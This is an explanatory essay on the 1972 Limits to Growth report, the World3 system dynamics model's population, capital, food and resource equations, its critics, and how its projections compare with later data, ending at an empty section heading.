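# The Limits to Growth World Model and Its Critics

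## The 1972 report, its authors and the kind of model they built

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a popular report on how long the world's population and industry can keep growing. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Club of Rome, a private association of businessmen, scientists and officials. They based their argument on World3, a computer model that treats the world as a single unit and simulates it from 1900 to 2100. If past policies continue, industrial output in the model rises until resources become too costly to obtain, then falls steeply, and population does the same some years later. The book sold millions of copies, and economists attacked it from the day of its launch. It can now be checked against half a century of data, which makes it a good case for studying long-range forecasting,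 provided one can settle whether its authors intended a forecast.

### The commission and the launch

The Club of Rome began in April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty people from ten countries at the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome. By 1972 the Club had about seventy members, none of them in public office. They believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl, inflation and other problems affected one another, and that governments failed because they took up each problem separately. But they lacked a method for studying all the problems at once.

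Jay Forrester of MIT offered the Club of Rome a modelling method. He had designed air-defence systems in the late 1940s and early 1950s, then turned to modelling factories and cities. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, describes how quickly the work on a world model progressed. Forrester spoke to the Club in Bern on 29 June 1970. A rough model, World1, was ready within weeks, and on 20 July Club members arrived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to study and discuss it for ten days. The Volkswagen Foundation then gave $250,000 for a one-year project under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows.

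Forrester took no direct part in that project. He revised the sketch into World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* (1971). World2 has five main variables: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Meadows's team of seventeen, from the United States, Germany, Norway, Turkey, Iran and India, used World2 as the prototype for World3, splitting it into more detailed sectors and looking for data to fit. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies* (1982), by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, World1 had about 40 equations and World3 about 200. Hecox writes that World2 and World3 had the same essential structure and conclusions. Since World3 was built from World2, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

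The team presented preliminary results in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro. In a commentary at the back of the book, the Club's executive committee recalled questions and criticisms at these meetings but no substantial disagreement. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the mostly Latin American audience in Rio reacted strongly against the findings, arguing that the crisis had already arrived for two-thirds of humanity. Some of them later built a rival model.

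Potomac Associates, a new research organisation in Washington, handled publication. It hired an editor, an illustrator and a public relations firm, and the newspapers had the story by 27 February 1972. The Xerox Corporation paid for a symposium at the Smithsonian Institution on 2 March, which some 250 guests attended. Meadows's team did not release the full equations until more than two and a half years later, in the technical report *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, though a few groups of critics saw drafts. Most of the first reviewers were therefore arguing about a model they could not inspect, which hurt the book's reputation among scientists.

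### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester's method, system dynamics, represents a system as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as people or machines, and a flow is a rate per year that raises or lowers it. The computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, uses them to update the stocks, and repeats this in small time steps.

For a herd of 100 goats on an island, the herd is the stock, births are its inflow and deaths its outflow. If births each year equal half the herd, more goats mean more births, which in turn mean more goats. This is a reinforcing loop, which Meadows and colleagues call a positive feedback loop. Unchecked, it produces exponential growth, in which the stock increases by a constant percentage each year rather than by a constant amount, as in linear growth.

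The doubling time of exponential growth, in years, is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate (the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7). A miser who hides $10 a year under a mattress has $100 after ten years. If the miser then invests the $100 at 7 per cent, it becomes $107 after one year, $114.49 after two and about $200 after ten. Meadows and colleagues applied the same calculation to world population and industrial production. In 1650 the population was about half a billion and growing at 0.3 per cent a year, a doubling time of nearly 250 years. In 1970 it was 3.6 billion and growing at 2.1 per cent, a doubling time of 33 years. Industrial production was growing at 7 per cent, a doubling time of ten years.

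Exponential growth reaches a fixed limit abruptly. The book illustrates this with a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers its pond on day 30, having covered only half of it on day 29. A pond twice as large would take only one more day to cover. Much of the book's case rests on this arithmetic, because it implies that underestimating a limit by a factor of two changes the date of the crisis by only one doubling time. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only as long as the percentage growth rate does not fall.

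Now suppose the island has grass for 1,000 goats, and let the death rate rise with crowding, from 5 per cent a year at 100 goats to 50 per cent at 1,000. More goats mean more deaths, and more deaths mean fewer goats. This is a balancing loop. If H is the size of the herd, then

next year's H = H + 0.5 × H − 0.5 × H × (H / 1,000).

The herd reaches 511 after five years and 951 after ten, and creeps up towards 1,000, where births and deaths cancel.

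The last change to the model is a delay. Grass takes time to thin out and goats take time to starve, so each year's death rate now depends on the size of the herd two years earlier. The herd passes 1,000 in year seven, when the death rate still reflects the 607 goats of year five. It peaks at about 1,370 in year nine and drops to about 725 by year fourteen before recovering. The birth rate and the grass are the same as before, so the delay alone has turned a smooth levelling off into an overshoot.

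In a worse case, the surplus goats tear out the roots, the island can no longer feed 1,000, and the herd never regains its old size. Meadows and colleagues point to deer and goats that have done this where they had no natural enemies. They wanted to find out whether the world as a whole would approach its limit smoothly, overshoot it and oscillate, or overshoot it and damage the limit itself. They called these patterns "behaviour modes". In *Beyond the Limits* (1992), Meadows, Meadows and Randers explained when each occurs. Growth levels off smoothly if people receive prompt and accurate signals about the limit and respond quickly, or if they choose to stop well short of it. If signals or responses are delayed, growth gives way to oscillation when the environment can recover and to collapse when the damage is irreversible.

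World3 does the same bookkeeping as the goat example but with far more stocks, including population, industrial capital, cultivated land and persistent pollution. It also has several kinds of delay. A baby takes about fifteen years to become a possible parent, some carcinogens may take twenty years to produce symptoms, and factories cannot switch overnight from one use to another. Meadows and colleagues compare the situation to a blindfolded driver steering on a passenger's instructions, who is safe only at low speed. The comparison is apt if the road ends somewhere ahead, the end stays put as the car approaches, and the passenger is slow to speak. Critics of the book have disputed all three conditions, above all that the end stays put.

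### What the book concluded

The book's central conclusion was that if the trends of 1972 in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. Meadows and colleagues added that people could alter the trends and reach a lasting "global equilibrium", with population and capital constant and everyone's basic material needs met. Education, art, research and other pursuits that use few resources could still grow. People would be more likely to reach this equilibrium the sooner they began working towards it.

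The first evidence for the warning is the standard run, which assumes that historical policies and values continue. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly matching the historical record. About 95 per cent of the original nonrenewable resources are still in the ground in 1970, but industry then draws them down quickly. As they dwindle, each further ton takes more capital to obtain, so less remains for investment in new factories. Eventually investment falls behind depreciation, and the industrial base shrinks along with the services and farming that depend on it. Because of delays in the system, population keeps rising for a while, until shortages of food and medical care push up the death rate. Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off the printed graph and kept the time axis vague on purpose. The 1974 technical report was more definite. In it,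 industrial output and food per person peak around 2015, population peaks at about 7 billion around 2030, and persistent pollution peaks around 2035 at eleven times its 1970 level. The book's other runs, with more generous assumptions about resources and technology, mostly end in a different kind of collapse.

### Forecast or scenario?

People have argued over the status of these curves ever since. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast is a claim that something will very probably happen. A conditional forecast is a claim that something is likely if certain assumptions hold and certain policies continue. An exploratory forecast covers a wide range of possibilities, with less concern for how plausible each one is. The Office classified World3 as a conditional forecast.

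*The Limits to Growth* states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and that the graphs predict "only in the most limited sense of the word". Its authors trusted each run only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, since nobody knew how people would behave after that. They compared this to predicting the path of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go or where it will land takes exact information about the throw and the wind. They thought World3 could supply the first kind of knowledge about the world economy but not the second.

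Yet some passages in *The Limits to Growth* read as predictions rather than hypothetical scenarios. After presenting the standard run, the book says that, without major change in the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within ...". It says further revisions are unlikely to alter its broad conclusions substantially, and it calls technological optimism the most common and most dangerous reaction to its findings. The Club of Rome's executive committee denied that the project was "a piece of futurology" but then demanded a significant change of direction within the decade. Given these statements, it is not surprising that the press concentrated on predictions of world collapse, as Hecox reports.

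The disclaimers concern numbers and dates, while the confidence concerns the structure of the model, so the two can be reconciled. Meadows and colleagues held that the feedback loops largely determine the behaviour mode, so that even large errors in the data would shift the timing of a collapse without preventing it. But this argument relies heavily on the comparison with the ball. We know that a thrown ball comes down because the physics is settled and people have observed millions of balls. The loops of World3 were hypotheses about a single case, which a small team had put together in about eighteen months. If the loops are wrong or incomplete, the confidence in collapse is unfounded, however cautious Meadows and colleagues were about dates.

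The book can still be tested despite its disclaimers. Researchers can check each assumed relationship against evidence and compare the curves with the historical record for the years before the projected downturn. They can also ask whether the conditions of the standard run still hold, since a collapse averted by policy would not refute a conditional warning. But they cannot fairly fault the book for getting a particular date wrong.

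### Later versions and early critics

The authors revised World3 twice and published a book each time. *Beyond the Limits* (1992) used an updated model, World3/91, and gave a stronger warning, that humanity was already using many resources and releasing many pollutants faster than was sustainable. In its run without policy change, food production starts to fall after 2015 and industry declines soon afterwards. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* followed in 2004 with ten scenarios. *A Synopsis* of that book, by Meadows, Randers and Meadows, puts the population peak under business as usual at more than 7 billion, around 2030.

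In both revisions, Meadows and colleagues continued to deny that they were making predictions while presenting the model's results as if they were forecasts. In 1992 they called their conclusions "a conditional warning, not a dire prediction", but also wrote that World3 showed "in no uncertain terms" that collapse within a few decades was the most likely result of carrying on unchanged. In 2004 they stated that the model does not make predictions, but also quoted with approval the energy economist Matthew Simmons, who had marvelled at how accurate the 1972 book's basic trend extrapolations still were. If a match with later data counts in the model's favour, a mismatch must count against it.

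Economists objected early, arguing chiefly that the models gave too little room to prices, substitution and technical progress. They included Wilfred Beckerman in Britain and William Nordhaus of Yale, whose 1973 paper criticized World2. Science policy researchers at the University of Sussex obtained drafts of the technical report, examined World3 sector by sector and published their findings as *Models of Doom* (1973). One of them, Christopher Freeman, titled his chapter "Malthus with a Computer", after the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. Freeman nevertheless ranked the model, in a passage that Hecox quotes, among the "most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science".

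## How population, capital and food drive growth in World3

The 1974 technical report sets out World3 in 149 numbered equations, and WorldDynamics, an open-source version of the model, reprints them all with their table functions. Forty-eight equations describe population, 35 capital, 45 agriculture, 8 nonrenewable resources and 10 persistent pollution. The other three only calculate shares of total output. Population and capital drive growth because people have children who grow up to have children, and factories make machines for more factories. Agriculture, resources and pollution determine how long that growth can continue.

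| Sector | Main stocks | What it takes from other sectors | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People in four age groups | Food, services and industrial output per person; pollution | Number of consumers; labour force |
| Capital | Industrial and service capital | Extraction share; demand for farm investment; labour force | Industrial output and services |
| Agriculture | Farmed and unfarmed land, farm inputs, soil fertility | Industrial output; population; pollution | Food; pollution from farm inputs |
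| Nonrenewable resources | A single resource stock | Population; industrial output per person | Extraction share |
| Persistent pollution | A single pollution stock | Resource use; farm inputs | Shorter lives; less fertile soil |

### One step of the calculation

At each time step, World3 uses its stocks of people, capital, land, soil fertility, remaining resources and accumulated pollution to compute output, food, births, deaths and the other flows. These flows then update the stocks. Every feedback loop runs through at least one stock, so the model cannot adjust instantly.

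Sanderson (1992), in *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions*, follows the economy through one such step. Julien and Freeman (1974), two members of the Sussex group, give the constants he leaves out in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* Suppose the world has $100 of industrial capital. Capital goes first to mines and wells, which need 5 per cent while resources are plentiful, leaving $95 to make goods. It takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of goods a year, so output is $31.70. People consume 43 per cent of that, or $13.60. Farming and services might receive another 22 per cent, about $7. The remaining 35 per cent, $11.10, becomes new industrial capital. A fourteenth of the old stock, $7.10, wears out that year, so the next year begins with about $104.

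### The growth rate of capital

The equation behind the example is

output = capital × (1 − extraction share) × utilisation ÷ capital-output ratio.

Utilisation is the fraction of capital in use, normally 1. To find how fast capital grows, multiply output by the reinvested share, subtract depreciation and divide by capital:

growth rate = reinvested share × (1 − extraction share) × utilisation ÷ capital-output ratio − 1 ÷ lifetime.

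With the model's constants, capital grows at a rate of 0.35 × 0.95 × 1 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 14, or 0.111 − 0.071, which is just under 4 per cent a year. Capital and output therefore double every 18 years. If population grows at 2.1 per cent, as it did in 1970, output per person rises by a little under 2 per cent a year. Industrial production was actually growing at 7 per cent a year then, faster than in the model.

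The reinvested share is the industrial output left after all other uses. According to the tables in WorldDynamics, farming and services each take 10 per cent of industrial output when their own output per person matches the level people want at their income. The reinvested share is then 37 per cent. If food or services fall short of that level, they take more and the reinvested share falls. Capital stops growing once that share drops to about 23 per cent. It also stops growing if the share stays at 35 per cent but extraction uses about 39 per cent of capital, as can happen when the resource stock runs low.

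Julien and Freeman objected that a model meant to cover two centuries treated so many quantities as fixed. The capital-output ratio of 3 came from an American study, although the economist Simon Kuznets had found industrial ratios between 2 and 8 even among the most industrialised countries. With everything else in the formula unchanged, a ratio of 2 gives growth of 9.5 per cent a year, and a ratio of 8 makes capital shrink by 3 per cent. Growth rates in real economies would vary less, because countries with high ratios may have longer-lived capital or save more, but the calculation shows that the modelled growth rate is very sensitive to this ratio. The split of output among sectors came from a snapshot of 58 non-communist countries in 1968. Using it this way assumes that poor countries will pass through the same proportions as they grow, but Julien and Freeman pointed out that the United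 States had not retraced England's path.

Julien and Freeman report that Meadows's team tried a lifetime of 21 years, found that the modelled world then collapsed in 1970, and concluded that 14 was probably right. The change has a large effect because, under the formula, a 21-year lifetime raises growth to over 6 per cent. Tuning a constant to match the past is common practice, but it means that the fit between World3 and the years from 1900 to 1970 is partly built in and is not independent evidence for the model.

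Labour hardly affects output in World3. Sanderson notes that it limits production only when population is falling fast, and that workers' training makes no difference. The model's utilisation table shows an even weaker effect than he describes, with capital still running at 90 per cent when jobs outnumber workers by three to one. An extra person therefore eats, uses resources and lowers output per head, but adds almost nothing to production. In Julien and Freeman's view, this amounted to assuming that skilled workers were abundant and could move freely to wherever industry needed them.

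One of World3's builders later listed the structural assumptions that seemed most dubious and also important enough to worry about. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, quotes the list: the constant capital-output ratio, investment as a remainder, and the weak contribution of labour. All three belong to the capital sector. The constant ratio affects whether capital keeps growing, as well as when a crisis comes. If each additional machine added less output than the one before, as economists usually assume, the ratio would rise with the capital stock. At a ratio of about 4.7, with the other constants as above, new investment would only cover depreciation, and capital would level off even without a resource or food limit. Technical progress would lower the ratio, and World3's steady exponential growth requires the two effects to cancel exactly.

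### Population

World3 divides people into those under 15, those aged 15 to 44, those aged 45 to 64, and those of 65 and over. In each step some of each group die, and a fraction of the survivors moves up to the next group. Death rates depend on life expectancy. When it is 40 years, 2.4 per cent of children under 15 die each year; when it is 70, only 0.23 per cent do. Life expectancy is a product of five terms:

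life expectancy = 28 years × food × health services × crowding × pollution.

Each term after the first is a multiplier that the model looks up in a table. The food multiplier is 1 at a subsistence diet of 230 kilograms a year, measured in plant food, 1.2 at twice that and 1.4 at five times that. The health services multiplier is 1.6 at $40 per person a year and 2 at $100. If crowding and pollution had no effect, a world with twice the subsistence diet and $40 of health services per person would have a life expectancy of 28 × 1.2 × 1.6, or 54 years. Crowding shortens lives in a poor world and lengthens them slightly at middling incomes, while pollution has little effect until it reaches many times its 1970 level. Because the terms are multiplied together, good health services cannot make up for an almost complete lack of food.

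For births, World3 counts half the people aged 15 to 44 as women and spreads each woman's children over 30 years. The number of children lies between the biological maximum and the number parents want:

births per woman = maximum × (1 − effectiveness) + desired × effectiveness.

Fertility control in World3 covers every means of limiting births, including abortion and abstinence, and becomes more effective with spending on family planning. If women would have ten children without any control but want four, and control is 90 per cent effective, they have 10 per cent of ten plus 90 per cent of four, or 4.6 children on average.

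Industrial growth acts mainly on the number of children parents want. The model starts from four children and multiplies by a social norm, which falls from 1.25 where there is no industrial output to 1 at $200 per person and 0.75 at $800. Meadows and colleagues took their reasoning from the economist J. J. Spengler, who described parents as weighing the value of another child against its cost. School laws and pensions reduce what a child contributes to the family, while the costs of housing, education and the mother's lost opportunities rise. As evidence, they plotted birth rates against national income and cited surveys in which fewer people in richer countries wanted more than four children. They put a delay between income and family size because social adjustment "may take a generation or two to complete". Parents also have extra children to replace those they expect to lose, and their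 expectations lag behind actual life expectancy. Because of these delays, a population can keep growing fast long after conditions favor smaller families.

Income also has a short-term effect that works in the opposite direction. When income is rising faster than families are used to, they want more children. When income is steady, the model multiplies the desired number by 0.7. People in a rich and stable World3 therefore want at least 4 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 2.1, children, which is the number that keeps a population constant, and fertility goes lower only if income falls.

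Critics were gentler on this sector than on the others. Julien and Freeman compared it favourably with the resource sector, which they called very weak. Sanderson's main complaint was that it left out education, which affects mortality, fertility and workers' productivity. Meadows and colleagues had already partly answered this, writing that the income curve summarised many social changes, and that income was not the only influence on family size and not necessarily a direct one. That defence holds as long as schooling, contraception and industry advance together, but Bangladesh went from nearly seven births per woman in the early 1970s to a little over two while it was still a poor country.

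Fertility has fallen since 1972, as the model implies, but in many countries it has dropped below the model's floor of 2.1 births per woman. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, which compiles United Nations estimates, puts world fertility at 5.3 births per woman in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and about 2.2 in 2026. Life expectancy rose from 46 years in 1950 to nearly 74. Annual population growth has fallen from 2.1 per cent in 1970 to 0.83 per cent, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which gives a total of 8.30 billion for July 2026. Growth has slowed because people have fewer children, much as the model's curves imply with rising income, and without the rise in deaths that ends growth in the standard run. UN News (2024) reported that more than half of all countries had fertility below 2.1, and that nearly a fifth, including China, Italy and South Korea, had fewer than 1.4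 births per woman. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that the world as a whole probably fell below replacement in 2026.

World3 does better on momentum, the growth that continues after fertility falls because so many young people have yet to become parents. Meadows and colleagues expected a population to grow for as long as 70 years after fertility dropped below replacement. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports that the UN's medium projection peaks at about 10.3 billion people in 2084, nearly six decades from now. But the standard run's population totals were too low, as the world already has over a billion more people than the run has at its peak.

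### Food

Food production in World3 is arable land times yield, less 30 per cent for land that farmers do not harvest in a given year and 10 per cent for losses. Yield depends on soil fertility and on farm inputs such as fertiliser and machinery. These inputs have sharply diminishing returns. The first $40 per hectare triples the yield, but raising inputs from $200 to $1,000 per hectare increases it only from 5.4 to 10 times the level without inputs.

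Society can also bring new land into use. The best land is cleared first, so the cost rises. Clearing a hectare costs $1,500 when half of the world's potentially arable land is still unused, and $7,400 when a tenth is. World3 compares the extra food from a dollar spent on clearing land with that from a dollar spent on inputs. It splits the money evenly if the two are equal and otherwise favours the better return. This is the closest the model comes to an economist's description of a farmer's choice, though it does not use prices.

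Land also leaves cultivation permanently. Cities and factories cover some of it, taking up 0.005 hectares per person at the lowest incomes and 0.09 at the American income of 1970. Some erodes, and more intensive farming speeds this up. A hectare that produces four times its natural yield lasts about a sixth as long as one farmed at that yield, and a hectare that produces nine times its natural yield lasts a hundredth as long. Persistent pollution, partly from farm inputs, lowers the soil's fertility.

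Soil recovers faster if farmers maintain it. In World3, recovery takes twenty years with no maintenance and about eight years when 4 per cent of inputs go to maintenance, the share the model assumes when people are just at subsistence. When food runs short, the model cuts maintenance to put more inputs into the current crop. The soil then recovers more slowly, which reduces later harvests. This reinforcing loop can turn a shortage into a lasting loss of capacity to grow food.

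A food shortage reaches industry through investment. The amount of food that people want rises with income, from 230 kilograms per person a year to 1,250 at the American level. When supply matches that target, farming takes 10 per cent of industrial output. At half the target it takes 20 per cent, and at a quarter 30 per cent. With services held at 10 per cent, the growth formula gives the consequences:

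| Food as a share of the target | Output going to farming | Reinvested in industry | Growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full target | 10% | 37% | 4.6% a year |
| Half | 20% | 27% | 1.4% a year |
| A quarter | 30% | 17% | −1.8% a year |

When food is short, people in World3 therefore stop building factories, and having fewer factories eventually means less fertiliser. Sanderson describes agriculture as having priority in the model, with industry taking what is left. Consumption keeps its 43 per cent share throughout, so people let the industrial base wear out before they give up any consumer goods to feed themselves. That is hard to believe of a society in a prolonged famine, and it is a good reason not to trust any run past the start of its collapse.

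Julien and Freeman asked why returns should be constant in industry and services but diminishing in farming and mining. They saw no reason in the evidence for such pessimism. They reported the modellers' answer that the physical world is finite, and that people must turn to worse soils and poorer ores as they use up the good ones. The modellers added that technical progress had offset the rising cost in the past, but was itself running into diminishing returns and would soon fail to keep up. Julien and Freeman replied that nobody knew the new long-run trends. World3 was also criticised for ignoring better seeds, but Meadows and colleagues could answer that the original equations already included the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding grain varieties in the 1960s.

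Food production has so far needed less land than the modellers' figures implied. Meadows's team tested the capital sector on its own using a series in which arable land grew from 0.9 billion hectares in 1900 to 1.6 billion in 1980 and 2.3 billion in 2020. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the UN (FAO) estimates that cropland covered only about 1.6 billion hectares in the early 2020s. Farmers met most of the extra demand with higher yields. By the FAO's estimates, the average food supply rose from about 2,400 kilocalories per person a day in the mid-1970s to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s, while population roughly doubled.

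Cereal yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s. This does not refute World3's food sector, because the model's input curve can accommodate the increase and food per person in the standard run keeps rising until about 2015 anyway. Food per person has not fallen since then, which counts slightly against the standard run, though *The Limits to Growth* treated its dates as imprecise. The evidence counts more strongly against the erosion curve, which ties high yields to rapid loss of land, because the area planted with cereals has grown slightly as yields tripled.

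### Policies as switches

Users test a policy in World3 by choosing the year it begins. Many equations contain two versions of a constant or table, and a switch, written as "clip" in WorldDynamics, replaces the old version with the new one from that year on. These switches can change the capital-output ratio, the lifetime of capital, resource use and pollution per unit of output, and crop yields, among other things. Separate switches for births can make birth control perfect, set the desired family size at two children, or make births equal deaths.

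In the standard run, nearly all the old and new versions are identical, so switching between them changes nothing until someone edits the new one. The exception is medicine, where from 1940 on, $20 of health services per person raises life expectancy by 40 per cent instead of 10. This helps the model reproduce the fast fall in death rates after that date.

The technology changes in the 1972 book's runs take effect in 1975. In one run, recycling cuts the use of new resources per unit of output to a quarter. Another run cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter, and a third doubles yields. Meadows and colleagues did not give World3 a general variable for technology because, they argued, birth control pills, high-yield grains and offshore drilling rigs each act on a different part of the system. Anyone testing a technology therefore had to decide which equation it would change.

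The switch that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter is generous in one respect, because the whole world adopts the improvement at once and the switch itself adds no cost. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that such speed was not politically feasible. But the improvement happens only once. It offsets two doublings of output, which take about 36 years at 4 per cent growth. An improvement of 2 per cent a year would take about 70 years to reach the same point, but it would continue afterwards. Sanderson named the lack of continuing technical change as a main reason why output collapses in the model. The version from the 2004 book partly meets this objection. Its translation into another programming language, OpenModelica's *Meadows' World Model (2004 Edition)*, includes changing technology in both the resource and the pollution sectors.

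### What the model leaves out

Meadows and colleagues were open about most of the omissions. World3 has no countries, trade, migration, climate or politics. It has one average population, one resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. It also has no wars or epidemics, and they argued that this biased the model towards optimism, since such events could only end growth sooner. They defended the simplicity by arguing that people must be able to understand a first model, and that the basic links among people, food, investment and output were the same everywhere. Critics pointed out that the model also lacks education, prices, and technical progress that speeds up when something becomes scarce. Leaving these out biases the model towards pessimism, because each would help the world adapt.

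World3's lack of regions is a less obvious gap, and its use of averages also distorts the curves. Suppose half the world eats half the subsistence diet and the other half eats three and a half times subsistence. The average is twice subsistence, for which World3 gives a food multiplier of 1.2. Separate calculations for the two halves give 0.5 and about 1.3, an average of 0.9, so the model shows a fairly well-fed world when half of it is starving. Meadows and colleagues replied that the data behind the curves already reflected inequality, but that is true only as long as inequality stays as it was when they collected the data. Regions also affect the timing of a crisis. Sanderson has an imaginary economist object that land would not degrade everywhere at once, so the first places to suffer would give the rest time to respond.

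Later work shows that a world model can include more than World3 does. Lanz, Dietz and Swanson (2014) built a growth model in which parents choose how many children to have, research raises productivity, and farmland is finite. It closely reproduces world population, output, productivity growth and cropland from 1960 to 2010. Reproducing the past is a weak test, as the 14-year lifetime of capital in World3 shows, but this model can at least represent people responding to scarcity through research.

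Julien and Freeman report that Meadows's team defended leaving out prices by arguing that a change in supply changes the price, which then brings about a social response, so World3 can go straight from the change in supply to the response. The farm sector works this way, with investment rising as food falls short. Julien and Freeman objected that price changes also affect expectations and often exaggerate the change in supply that caused them. Omitting prices also works only where the modellers included the response, and they made industry's resource use per person depend on income alone. In the standard run, factories therefore go on using as much ore per person at any given income even when it becomes more expensive to obtain.

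## The nonrenewable resource assumption

Julien and Freeman called World3's resource sector very weak, yet this sector ends growth in the standard run. The sector's eight equations treat everything people dig or pump out of the ground as a single substance. The outcome depends on how much of that substance there is, how fast people use it, and how much capital they need to extract what remains.

### One stock, used faster as people grow richer

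The stock begins in 1900 at 1 trillion (10^12) units, and nothing ever adds to it. Hecox points out that in World2, too, resources were the only one of the five main variables without an inflow, because Forrester took them to be irreplaceable. Each year the stock shrinks by

use = population × use per person.

Use per person depends on income, which the model measures as industrial output per person. WorldDynamics reprints the curve as a list of points, which include these:

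| Industrial output per person | $200 | $400 | $800 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units used per person per year | 0.85 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

A unit is roughly what the average person used in 1970, so it does not correspond to a ton of any particular material. Meadows and colleagues started from two points, the world average of one unit at $230 and the American average of about seven units at $1,600. They assumed that other countries would follow the American path, on which use climbs steeply and then levels off as people who own enough goods spend extra income on services. Steel consumption in different countries, and the history of American steel and copper use, roughly followed this shape.

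The curve is very steep around the 1970 average income. Doubling income from $200 to $400 triples resource use per person, while doubling it from $800 to $1,600 adds only 30 per cent. With population growing at 2.1 per cent a year and income per person at a little under 2 per cent, total resource use in the early 1970s would grow by more than 5 per cent a year.

### Why doubling the stock gains so little time

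By this curve the average person in 1970 used about 1.1 units, and 3.6 billion people used about 4 billion. At that rate 1 trillion units last 250 years, which is the supply Meadows and colleagues said they had assumed. (About 5 per cent of the stock has gone by 1970 in the standard run, so the remaining supply is nearer 240 years.)

The stock runs out much sooner if use keeps growing. Let s be the number of years it lasts at constant use, and r the yearly growth rate of use. Over T years, people use (e^(rT) − 1) / r times the starting yearly amount. The stock is empty when this equals s, so

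T = ln(1 + rs) / r.

With s = 250 and growth of 4 per cent, T is ln(11) / 0.04, or about 60 years. Doubling the stock raises s to 500 and T to ln(21) / 0.04, or about 76 years. The second trillion units would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but they add only about 16 years when use grows at 4 per cent a year.

The size of the initial stock, estimated at 1 trillion units, matters greatly once resource use levels off. World3's own curve caps annual use per person at seven units, so a steady population of 10 billion at that cap would use 70 billion units a year. The original stock would last 14 years at that rate, and a stock a thousand times larger would last more than 14,000. The larger stock would last only about 230 years if use grew at 4 per cent a year, but that calculation does not justify a poor estimate of the stock, because it assumes that use keeps growing.

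### How scarcity stops growth

Depletion stops growth in World3 long before the resource stock runs out. A second table sets the extraction share, which is the fraction of industrial capital used to obtain resources, according to how much of the original stock is left. The last column below is calculated with the capital growth formula, with 35 per cent of output reinvested in industry.

| Stock remaining | Extraction share | Growth of industrial capital |
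|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 3.9% a year |
| 50% | 10% | 3.4% a year |
| 40% | 20% | 2.2% a year |
| 30% | 50% | −1.3% a year |
| 20% | 70% | −3.6% a year |
| 10% | 90% | −6.0% a year |

Capital stops growing when extraction takes about 39 per cent of it. World3 interpolates linearly between the values in its tables, so extraction reaches that share when about a third of the resource stock is left.

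If resource use grows at 4 per cent a year from 1970, the share of capital used for extraction stays at 5 per cent until about 2008, and capital stops growing around 2019. Depletion therefore adds nothing to costs for nearly four decades, then stops capital growth within about 11 years. Industrial output per person in the standard run peaks earlier, around 2015, when farming and services are also competing for capital.

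World3 understates how much it would help to save materials, because the share of industrial capital it assigns to extraction does not depend on how much ore industry uses. Suppose half the stock has gone, and recycling then cuts the need for new ore to a quarter of its previous level. The stock will last longer, but the model still assigns 10 per cent of the world's industrial capital to mining, although a real mining industry would need less capital to produce a quarter as much ore.

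### The book's table of minerals

Meadows and colleagues also printed a table of 19 actual minerals and fuels in an earlier chapter of the 1972 book. World3 does not use this table, but the table became the most quoted evidence about the book's accuracy. For each mineral or fuel, it gives US Bureau of Mines figures for reserves, meaning known deposits that companies can mine profitably at present prices with present techniques.

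The static reserve index is the number of years reserves would last if use stayed constant, calculated by dividing reserves by current yearly use. Meadows and colleagues thought this misleading because the use of every mineral on their list was growing. They therefore added an exponential reserve index, ln(1 + rs) / r, where s is the static index and r is the yearly growth rate of use. They also repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, to allow for new discoveries.

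Known petroleum reserves were 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at a constant rate of use (the static index). Use was growing at 3.9 per cent a year, which shortens this to ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039, or 20 years (the exponential index). Five times the reserves would last ln(1 + 0.039 × 155) / 0.039, or 50 years, at the same growth rate. For copper, with known reserves of 308 million tons, a static index of 36 years and growth of 4.6 per cent a year, the same calculations give 21 years for known reserves and 48 years for five times as much.

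| Resource | Static index (years) | Growth of use per year | Exponential index (years) | With five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Zinc | 23 | 2.9% | 18 | 50 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7% | 22 | 49 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 6.4% | 31 | 55 |
| Iron | 240 | 1.8% | 93 | 173 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
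| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |

Growth in consumption shortens the longest resource lifetimes most. Coal loses 95 per cent of its static index, while gold loses less than a fifth. Meadows and colleagues chose chromium as their main illustration because it had one of the longest static indices. They calculated that even with perfect recycling from 1970 onwards, demand would exceed the known supply after 235 years.

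### Did the book predict exhaustion by the 1990s?

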